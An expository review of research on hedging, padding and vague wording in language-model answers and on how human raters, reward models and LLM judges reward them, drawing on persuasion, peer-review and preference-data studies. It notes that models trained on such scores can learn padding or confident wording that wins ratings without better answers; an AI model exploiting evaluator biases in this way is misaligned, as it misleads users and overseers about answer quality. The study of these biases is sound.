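# Hedging and Padding in Model Answers: Their Effect on Human and Automated Evaluators

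## What are hedging and padding, and who judges model answers?

Hedging is wording that softens a claim or marks it as doubtful, such as "one could argue" or "I'm not sure, but". Padding is wording that lengthens an answer without adding information the reader needs. Both matter to developers of AI language models because people and computer programs score the models' answers. Developers use these scores to rank models and to train them to give more of the kinds of answer that score well. If an evaluator gives a higher score for wording alone, a model can learn to use that wording without giving better answers.

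Whether that happens depends on the evaluator and the kind of wording. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869" and "many experts say it was 1869" both soften the same claim, but the reader learns only from the first that the writer might be wrong.

### What counts as a hedge

The term "hedge" comes from linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and he was more interested in categories than in doubt. People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken as a better one than a penguin, so Lakoff gave sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A hedge shifts the degree. "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or very close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin simply is one. Some hedges on his list sharpen a claim, and a speaker can use them with complete confidence.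 In Lakoff's example, Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but not one "strictly speaking", because he met the definition without holding the views that usually go with it.

Later work tied hedging to the speaker's commitment. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) defines a hedge as any expression that signals a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement, or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. Hyland found that academic writers hedge for several reasons. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" because "may" accurately reflects what she knows. She might also write "it seems that" to protect her reputation, since the claim could turn out to be wrong. Hedging is also a courtesy to her colleagues, because it leaves them room to decide for themselves, while a flat assertion only asks for their acceptance. Hyland notes that these motives overlap and that a hedge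 often can't be attributed to just one.

Expert writers hedge often. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with 20.0 in marketing and 9.6 in physics. His earlier comparison in three disciplines found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. Textbooks set out what a field already accepts, whereas articles make new claims that may prove wrong. The extra hedging in articles is partly diplomacy towards expert readers and partly accuracy. Marta, who also writes on research articles, reports the criticism that heavy hedging is a sign of academic cowardice and can leave a text ambiguous and uncommitted.

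Hedges in a language model's answers can usefully be divided by whether they attribute the doubt to anyone. In **stated uncertainty**, speakers attribute it to themselves, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it is X", which expresses doubt about a definite claim. For a language model, "doubt" can simply mean a real chance of error. Such a hedge is honest if it reflects real doubt and empty otherwise, and a reader usually needs to see many answers to tell which. Suppose a model opens only some answers with "I'm not sure", and those answers are right 60% of the time while the rest are right 95% of the time. The hedge then marks the answers worth checking. If hedged and unhedged answers are right equally often, or if the model hedges every answer with the same phrase, the hedge carries no information. **Calibration** is the agreement between the confidence an answer expresses and how often such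 answers are correct.

A **noncommittal hedge** raises a claim without committing the writer or any named source to it. "One could argue that X" leaves open whether the writer believes X, and "many experts say X" attributes the claim to unnamed people. The older name for such hedges is weasel words, and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for a category whose examples include "it could be argued".

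The border between the two kinds of hedge is not sharp. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, Ganter and Strube (2009) built software to detect hedges from sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged for weasel words, arguing that these words are closely related to Hyland's hedges. Many of the tagged phrases fell into three types: unnamed groups ("some people", "experts"), passive constructions ("it is believed") and adverbs such as "probably". But Wikipedia's guideline also listed "I think", which is a clear case of stated uncertainty. The editors may have objected to it because an encyclopedia article has no single author whose doubt it could report. Even trained annotators disagree over such cases. When four of them labelled the same 50 sentences, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

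Impersonal phrasing can be evasive, but it can also involve the reader in the reasoning. Hyland quotes an applied linguist who writes "One could conceivably conclude from this type of result that", and he takes the phrase as an invitation to the reader to reason along as an equal. The reader can check the inference because the result is on the page. When "one could argue" appears without evidence, the reader has no way to check the inference.

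### Vagueness, padding and length

**Vagueness** means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones that a reader could check, and it doesn't require hedging words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being, claims that are all roughly true but not very useful.

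**Padding** is narrower than length, since some questions need long answers. Experiments do not always separate the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe a bias towards longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing of substance, but their example of a lengthened answer is not pure padding. It expands a short sentence about exercise with mentions of jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred the longer text might well be responding to those details.

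All of these differ from **sycophancy**, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. A sycophantic answer can be short and confident.

### One question, five answers

The answers below are illustrations, not the output of any model. The question is: "In what year did the Suez Canal open?"

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
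| Padded | The Suez Canal is a well-known canal with a long and interesting history. As for the year in which the canal opened, the answer to that question is that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Stated uncertainty | I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Noncommittal hedge | One could argue that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Vague | The Suez Canal opened a long time ago, after years of work, and it changed trade and travel for many countries. |

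The canal opened in 1869, so every version except the vague one contains the right answer. The padded version uses 35 words to give the same answer that the plain one gives in six.

The version with stated uncertainty is the best of the five if the writer has a real chance of being wrong, but worse than the plain one if the writer is sure of the date. An evaluator that marks it below the plain answer is therefore not always wrong. The noncommittal version is harder to defend, because nobody argues about the year a canal opened and the phrase doesn't show how far to trust the date. The vague version is almost impossible to refute, but it doesn't answer the question.

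### Who scores the answers

Human raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users who vote on the answers they receive. Their judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use two kinds of **automated evaluators**. A **reward model** is trained on preference data, which records which of two answers people chose. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. An **LLM judge** is a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two.

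Evaluation is **pointwise** when the evaluator scores one answer alone and **pairwise** when it chooses between two. People and LLM judges can work either way. A reward model of the kind Bharadwaj and colleagues describe scores pointwise, and its scores for two answers can then be compared to choose between them. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. The format could well matter for padding. When the padded Suez answer appears beside the plain one, it is hard to miss that the 29 extra words add nothing, but an evaluator who sees only the padded answer has no shorter version to compare it with.

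The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. Here x is the gap between two answers' scores, and the result is the probability that the higher-scoring answer wins. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the gap stays the same. If padding added 0.4 points to any answer's score, the padded version would win about 60% of comparisons against the plain one.

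**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) uses this formula. People first compare pairs of answers. Developers then adjust a reward model until its scores, put into the formula, give a high probability to the answers people chose. Next, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No one has to write down what a good answer is. Any feature that the chosen answers tend to share can raise the reward model's scores, and length may be one such feature even where people chose the longer answers for their content.

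### How to test whether wording moves the score

A correlation between length and score, even across many answers, would not show that length raised the scores. Longer answers may also be more complete, include a worked example, or come from a stronger model, and an evaluator could be rewarding any of those. A real preference for length could also be missing from the raw figures if models write the longest answers to hard questions, where they are most often wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues reject simple correlation because it can conflate several features.

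They instead use **matched pairs**, which are two answers that differ in one feature of style but whose content is as similar as possible. The plain and padded Suez answers are one such pair. To produce many pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an original answer to amplify one feature, such as vagueness. The model then rewrites once more to produce a new base answer, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. They do this because a language model leaves traces on any text it rewrites, perhaps a smoother phrase or a lost detail, and this way both answers carry those traces. For each feature, the researchers also showed people 100 pairs, collected three judgements on each pair and used the majority judgement.

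The **skew rate** is the share of these pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with more of the tested feature. The **miscalibration rate** is the share in which an automated evaluator disagrees with the human majority. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy.

A skew rate above 50% is not a fault in itself. If people prefer the lengthened version in 70% of pairs, a good automated evaluator should prefer it in about 70% too. But an evaluator can have a skew rate close to people's and still disagree with them on many pairs. Suppose that in 100 pairs, people prefer the longer answer 50 times and a reward model prefers it 60 times. They could disagree on as few as 10 pairs or as many as 90, depending on how often they prefer the longer answer in the same pairs. The miscalibration rate measures how often they actually disagree. An evaluator that chose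 at random would disagree with the majority on about half the pairs.

Both measures ignore the size of the difference. A padded answer counts as the winner whether the reward model scores it higher by 2 points or by 0.01, although under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means that either answer is almost equally likely to be preferred. A reward model that slightly but consistently favors padding could therefore show a skew rate near 100%. Similarly, a human majority of two votes to one counts as much as a unanimous vote. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

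Hedges also make an answer longer, which makes their effect harder to measure. The Suez answer with stated uncertainty has 12 words, while the plain answer has six. If an evaluator favours length and penalises doubt, the two effects move the hedged answer's score in opposite directions, and the score shows only the net result. To separate them, an experimenter needs another version that is as long as the hedged one but expresses no doubt, such as "The Suez Canal is a canal that opened in the year 1869."

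## Do people rate padded answers higher?

People rate padded answers higher on average, though usually by a modest amount. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers lengthened psychology explanations and peer reviews without adding anything useful. People who vote on chatbot answers also tend to favour the longer one, but it may well contain more information.

### Why readers use length as a cue

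Readers can see how long an argument is with almost no effort, but judging its quality is harder. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe how people may come to assume that "length implies strength" if the strong messages they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. A long message would then persuade them more than a short one. In support, Wood and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which readers who seemed to rely on such rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

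That experiment doesn't isolate padding, because nine arguments have more content than three. A reader who can't assess each argument has some reason to be impressed by a larger number of them. But readers who judge by the number of arguments may give bad ones as much weight as good ones, since they often notice differences in quality only when they examine the content carefully.

How carefully people examine a message depends partly on what they have at stake. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied whether an issue affected people personally, how good the arguments were, and whether the source was an expert. The quality of the arguments was the main influence on people's attitudes when the issue affected them personally, but the source's expertise mattered most when it didn't. The researchers didn't vary length, but length is also a surface cue that readers can take in just as easily.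 A paid annotator who scores answers to other people's questions is probably closer to the reader with little at stake.

### Padding with the content held fixed

In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues reported that people find explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they include irrelevant neuroscience. The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so readers might have been responding to length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effects of neuroscience and length. The researchers prepared eight explanations for each of four findings, including that babies can do simple arithmetic. The good explanations came from researchers or textbooks, and the bad ones merely restated the finding. Each kind appeared with and without neuroscience, in both a short and a long version. The researchers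 lengthened the neuroscience-free explanations by adding superfluous wording about psychology.

Each participant rated one explanation per finding on a scale from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). The method section lists 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, although the abstract gives a total of 322. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, a difference of 0.22 points. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a difference of 0.71, so quality affected ratings about three times as much as length. The standard deviation of individual ratings was about 1.8 points, which makes the length effect only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings about as much as length did, and its effect was independent of length.

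This is weak evidence that people generally prefer padding. When Weisberg and colleagues analysed the four findings separately, length had a statistically significant effect for only one. Women rated the long explanations higher than the short ones (0.38 against −0.03) but men did not (0.27 against 0.33), and the researchers could not explain the difference. The average also combines two manipulations, because the researchers padded the explanations without neuroscience but trimmed those with it. The type of filler may also matter. In an earlier experiment they describe, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not.

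A larger trial found a clearer effect. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and lengthened each by hand. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out multiple-choice ratings in words and copied in the abstract of the paper under review. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. The researchers randomly assigned 458 evaluators to read either the original or the padded version of one review. The evaluators had all served at the conference as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers), and none knew that the experiment was about length.

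The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. When one evaluator read the padded version of a review and another read the original, the padded version got the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%).

The evaluators also scored four specific qualities on five-point scales, and padding raised all four. The largest gain, 0.83 points, was for whether the review covered everything it should. Padding adds text to each section without covering anything new, but someone skimming could easily mistake the extra text for thoroughness. Scores for how well the review supported its judgements rose by 0.31 and scores for understanding of the paper by 0.25. The judgements wouldn't seem better supported just because a copied abstract might have made the review slightly more convenient to read.

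Goldberg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people reward padding itself, because they assigned versions at random and tried not to improve the content. However, the trial used only ten reviews, nearly tripled their length and relied on volunteers. Peer reviews also differ from chatbot answers, since evaluators expect a review to be thorough, whereas someone who asks when the Suez Canal opened wants the date.

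### Longer explanations of AI answers

A comparable experiment with AI answers measured trust instead of perceived quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions, with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

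The researchers prompted the models for explanations of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave the answer and the model's confidence in it but no reasons. The researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded at every length, so the certainty of the wording can't account for the effect of length.

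Participants trusted answers with long explanations most, answers with short explanations less, and answers with no explanation least. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means that the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. For short explanations against none, it was over 100.

The extra confidence would have been useful if it had been mainly in correct answers. To check, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained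 useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that readers did not get from the longer explanations.

These explanations gave reasons, so they weren't padding in the strict sense. It is sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons that can be checked. Most participants probably couldn't check them, so a long explanation of a wrong answer would have looked much like a long explanation of a right one. On the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right less often than the model was.

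A smaller experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations from the model raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The experiment compared having an explanation with having none, so it bears less directly on length.

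### How well length predicts human choices

People show a similar, fairly weak preference for longer answers in two public collections of human judgements on chatbot answers, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. On the Chatbot Arena website, users ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. For PRISM, people from many countries rated several models' answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model apply a rule that selects the longer answer. The rule matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, and it applied to more than 96% of the pairs in each.

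A coin toss would match 50%, so length is a real but poor predictor that gets about 43 pairs in every 100 wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of about 0.3. The 57% figure also doesn't distinguish small gaps in length from large ones, so an answer ten words longer counts the same as one 300 words longer. Since a language model applied the rule, some of its judgements may not match a simple word count.

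Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined PRISM more closely, using 29,347 answers from 21 models. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt and from the same rater, so neither harder questions nor more generous raters could create a link between length and ratings. In a survey before the conversations, the 1,396 participants had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity, and the researchers built a text measure for each quality. Features the survey didn't ask about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as these measures were.

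PRISM's results don't establish that people care more about length than about accuracy. A program can count words exactly but can only roughly estimate how factual an answer is, and a rough measure tends to show a weaker association. PRISM's answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so another sentence may well contain something the reader wants. *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the same participants about two years later, again found that longer responses did better, even after controlling for traits such as how specific or opinionated a response was.

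Other datasets show effects of similar or smaller size. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, but that length alone could not effectively distinguish the two. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because models at the time wrote poorly in some of the languages. If so, the weaker preference was a reaction to bad text and does not show a limit on how much length readers reward.

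In Chatbot Arena, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of formatting, because long answers often have headings, lists and bold text as well. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in general Arena data, against 20% in PRISM. For bold and italic text, the figures were 60% and 2%. These figures measure how often a feature came up, not how much voters liked it, but they help interpret the 57% estimates. The rule that prefers longer answers worked about equally well in both collections even though formatting was much rarer in PRISM, so formatting probably doesn't fully explain why longer answers win. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Li and colleagues that estimated length to be a dominant style factor in crowdsourced votes. Statistically controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of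 the models.

### Are longer answers simply better?

People may choose longer answers because those answers are better. None of the preference datasets holds content fixed, so the 57% figure combines any bias towards length with a justified preference for fuller answers. Padding could also make some long answers less appealing, even though they win on their content, in which case the figure would understate how much readers value the content.

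In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. Annotators chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but they may have been responding to its quality or its length. The researchers therefore produced new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the better ones and asked the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

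In one set of results, the better output originally won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 percentage points above an even split. The researchers attribute 13.3 of those points to whatever goes with length and the other 7.0 to everything else. If the better output were shorter instead of longer, the 13.3 points would count against it and it would win only 43.7% of the time (50 + 7.0 − 13.3). Annotators would then choose the longer, supposedly weaker output slightly more often than not. Across the paper's three sets of results, only about a third of the original advantage remained once length was balanced.

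Even so, the researchers warn against treating the effect of length as pure bias. The longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and generating new versions to reach a target length may have changed the quality in other ways. If the new versions of the weaker outputs were better, the annotators were right to change their minds.

The objection applies much less to the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, whose longer reviews only repeated themselves or copied text from elsewhere. It also applies less to the padded psychology explanations, although the effect of padding there was small and inconsistent. Together these experiments show that readers can reward length that adds nothing useful, but not how much of the length preference in chatbot votes comes from this. Measuring that requires votes on matched pairs of chatbot answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such votes,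 but their example of a lengthened answer also contains new details.

### When readers resist padding

Expertise helps in some cases. In the 2008 neuroscience study, as Weisberg and colleagues recount it, experts thought the irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse, while non-experts found explanations more satisfying with it. But students taking a neuroscience course were more attracted to the irrelevant material than students from an introductory psychology pool. In the NeurIPS trial, experience of peer review didn't prevent the length effect. Meta-reviewers rewarded padding somewhat less than ordinary reviewers did (0.39 points against 0.58), but there were only 124 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the neuroscience experts did better because they knew which sentences were irrelevant, whereas a reviewer who is reading quickly may not notice that a paragraph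 repeats an earlier one.

If the theory behind the shortcut is right, readers with more time or more at stake should also rely less on length. The experiment on personal relevance supports the prediction about stakes. None of the studies of padding or AI explanations described above varied how long people had to read, so the prediction about time remains a plausible guess.

Useless material can sway people even when they compare two answers side by side. In a second experiment, Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people a good and a bad explanation together and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. The experiment used only the short versions of the explanations, so it didn't test length. Chatbot Arena's voters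 also see both answers together, and they still lean towards the longer one. A better test would show a padded answer alone to one group and beside the unpadded original to another.

Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments after a conversation gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. The priorities that participants had stated beforehand, such as factuality and creativity, didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know whether a user dislikes padding would therefore do better to look for a specific request. It is less clear whether telling evaluators to ignore length would work, since Goldberg and colleagues deliberately kept theirs unaware of it.

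## Do people rate hedged answers higher?

People usually don't rate hedged answers higher. In persuasion experiments and in records of people's choices between texts, hedged wording tends to do slightly worse than plain wording, though some hedges seem to do little or no harm. "I guess" makes a recommendation much less convincing, while "I believe" may not. But people can benefit from a hedge they dislike. In one experiment on medical questions, participants were less keen to use an AI system when some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", yet they got more of the questions right.

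### Hedges in human persuasion

Much of the early research treated hedges as part of "powerless" language, the style of speakers with low status. According to Oba and Berger's undated working paper *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, the anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges, hesitations and fillers such as "uh" than judges and expert witnesses did. Other researchers found that this style made witnesses seem less credible, and a 1998 meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper concluded that it tends to reduce persuasion. Most of the experiments added hedges, hesitations and fillers together, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the hedges.

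The few experiments on hedges alone have produced conflicting results. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message containing six different hedges was less persuasive than one containing none. Hosman and Siltanen (2011) found no effect, and Yeomans and colleagues (2020) found that hedges can help.

Some of the disagreement may come from where the hedges were placed. In *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008) tested hedges including "probably" and "possibly". They argue that hedging data can weaken an argument, but for interpretations of the data, they warn only against colloquial hedges. This distinction makes sense, because a writer who says that a survey "possibly" found 60% support casts doubt on a number anyone could look up, while one who says that the result "may" reflect the survey's timing is just being careful.

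Ratings also depend on what the hedged text is compared with. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising*, a 2010 paper on claims such as "Our nasal spray always helps you breathe freely", reports earlier studies in which readers found hedges and "pledges", such as "absolutely" and "undoubtedly", equally persuasive. Both could still be less persuasive than a plain claim, since emphatic promises may put readers off too.

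Oba and Berger suspected that earlier results conflicted because researchers had treated all hedges alike. They sorted hedges by how likely they make a claim sound and by whether they include "I", "me" or "my". In two experiments with 111 people each, participants chose one of two articles to read after seeing a comment that recommended the longer one. In the first experiment, 63% chose the recommended article when the comment was "This will be a great article". The same share did when it began with "I believe", but only 20% did when it began with "I guess". In the second, 68% chose the recommended article after the plain comment, 63% after "Looks to me like this will be a great article", and 44% after "Looks like this will be a great article".

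With about 37 people in each group, these experiments could easily miss a drop of ten points or more from "I believe". The difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The gap between "I believe" and "I guess" is too large to be explained by the small groups.

Oba and Berger argue that hedges affect persuasion by changing how confident the speaker seems. They predicted that this confidence would matter less when the speaker knew little about the subject, and tested this with 527 people who imagined buying a used car. When a trusted mechanic vouched for the car, "almost certainly" scored 4.88 for persuasion on a seven-point scale and "it feels like" scored 4.53. When the speaker knew little about cars, the scores were 3.64 and 3.68. A chatbot's hedges may therefore matter more to users who regard it as an expert. In *The Persuasive Impact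 of Different Types of Hedges*, Oba, Berger and Boghrati (2024) extended the research to online reviews and again attributed the effects to perceived confidence.

### Hedges in human preference data

Persuasion is only a rough guide to how people score model answers. Preference data is more direct evidence, though it comes from early chatbots and their predecessors. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure" and "maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", in four datasets that developers had used to train an open-source reward model.

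Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. A text with a weakener was therefore the preferred one about 47% of the time (4.47 divided by the sum of the two rates). In pairwise comparison, annotators preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. If "9%" means percentage points, the hedged text won about 45.5% of the time, a score gap of about 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The preference for longer answers in Chatbot Arena corresponds to a gap of about 0.3.

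Annotators didn't reward emphatic confidence either. Strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

"Bias" may be too strong a word, because nobody matched these texts for content, and the hedged ones may have been wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, answers with weakeners were correct 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. If the preference data followed the same pattern, an annotator who judged only accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged answers. One of the four datasets consists of synthetic comparisons, so some of the recorded choices may not have come from people.

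### Confident wording hides errors

If annotators reject hedged answers for being wrong, they must be able to spot the errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find. They gave five models hidden instructions about tone. One was to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

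Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each output and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
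| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the authoritative ones, the reverse of the researchers' count. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' figures are rough, since the 300 outputs include only about 60 for each of the five instructions, and the researchers don't claim to be unbiased judges. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the authoritative outputs that small corrections to the figures wouldn't change the overall result much.

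People may check confident claims less carefully, or a bad impression of the whole answer may affect how they judge its facts. The experiment offers some support for the second explanation. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an output written for a different prompt, people marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although the mismatch didn't make its facts any less true. Cautious outputs also received the lowest ratings for overall quality, so raters may have assumed they were wrong because they seemed poor.

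Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all outputs, but this probably overstates how much people like assertive wording. Raters gave a single score for how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and persuasive answers are usually good ones. Caution was also inappropriate for some of the tasks. A product description that sounds defensive and uncertain is a bad one even if every word is true. The instruction also changed the tone and length of the whole output, so the experiment can't show how a single "I'm not sure" would affect ratings.

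### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) isolated the opening phrase. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers shown were wrong.

One group of participants saw AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half opened with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". After the opening words, the answers were identical across the three groups. A fourth group had no AI answers. Participants could use any other source.

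| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with the AI, less confident in its answers and less keen to use it, but raised participants' own accuracy by about nine percentage points. All four differences from the unhedged group were statistically significant. One participant distrusted the system because its answers seemed "very non-committal", but hedging hardly changed participants' beliefs about whether the system was competent and honest.

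Impersonal hedges moved agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction as first-person hedges, but by less, and none of those differences was significant. However, when Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system. Within the impersonal group, people were also much less likely to agree with a hedged answer than with an unhedged one (70.9% against 84.7%). These results therefore don't show that only first-person hedges work.

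Accuracy rose even though the hedges carried no information. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a correct answer was as likely to start with "I'm not sure" as a wrong one. Participants who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made them warier of the system in general, which helped because half of its answers were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could well have led people to reject correct answers.

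People were also more likely to report searching the internet themselves after a first-person hedge (34.1% against 23.0%). A useful hedge should prompt this, but searching takes effort, and users may hold that against the system. A developer choosing among the three versions by how much people wanted to use them would have picked the impersonal hedges and ranked the version with the most accurate users last.

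### Hedges that carry information

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do mark the wrong answers. In their trivia game, an AI agent answered questions about obscure capital cities, and players chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up.

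The researchers first showed 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's answers. People relied on both confident openings and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, but after a hedge they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So people read an answer without a hedge as a confident one, however likely the model was to be wrong.

Another 25 people played 50 rounds in which Marvin hedged only his wrong answers. After about 20 rounds, they relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. When Marvin instead gave five confident wrong answers early on, players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, when his wording was reliable again. When he unnecessarily hedged five correct answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring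 20% of participants to filter out spammers, which probably inflated the scores. Still, the results suggest that people can quickly learn to use honest hedges, and that false confidence affects their decisions for longer than unnecessary hedging does.

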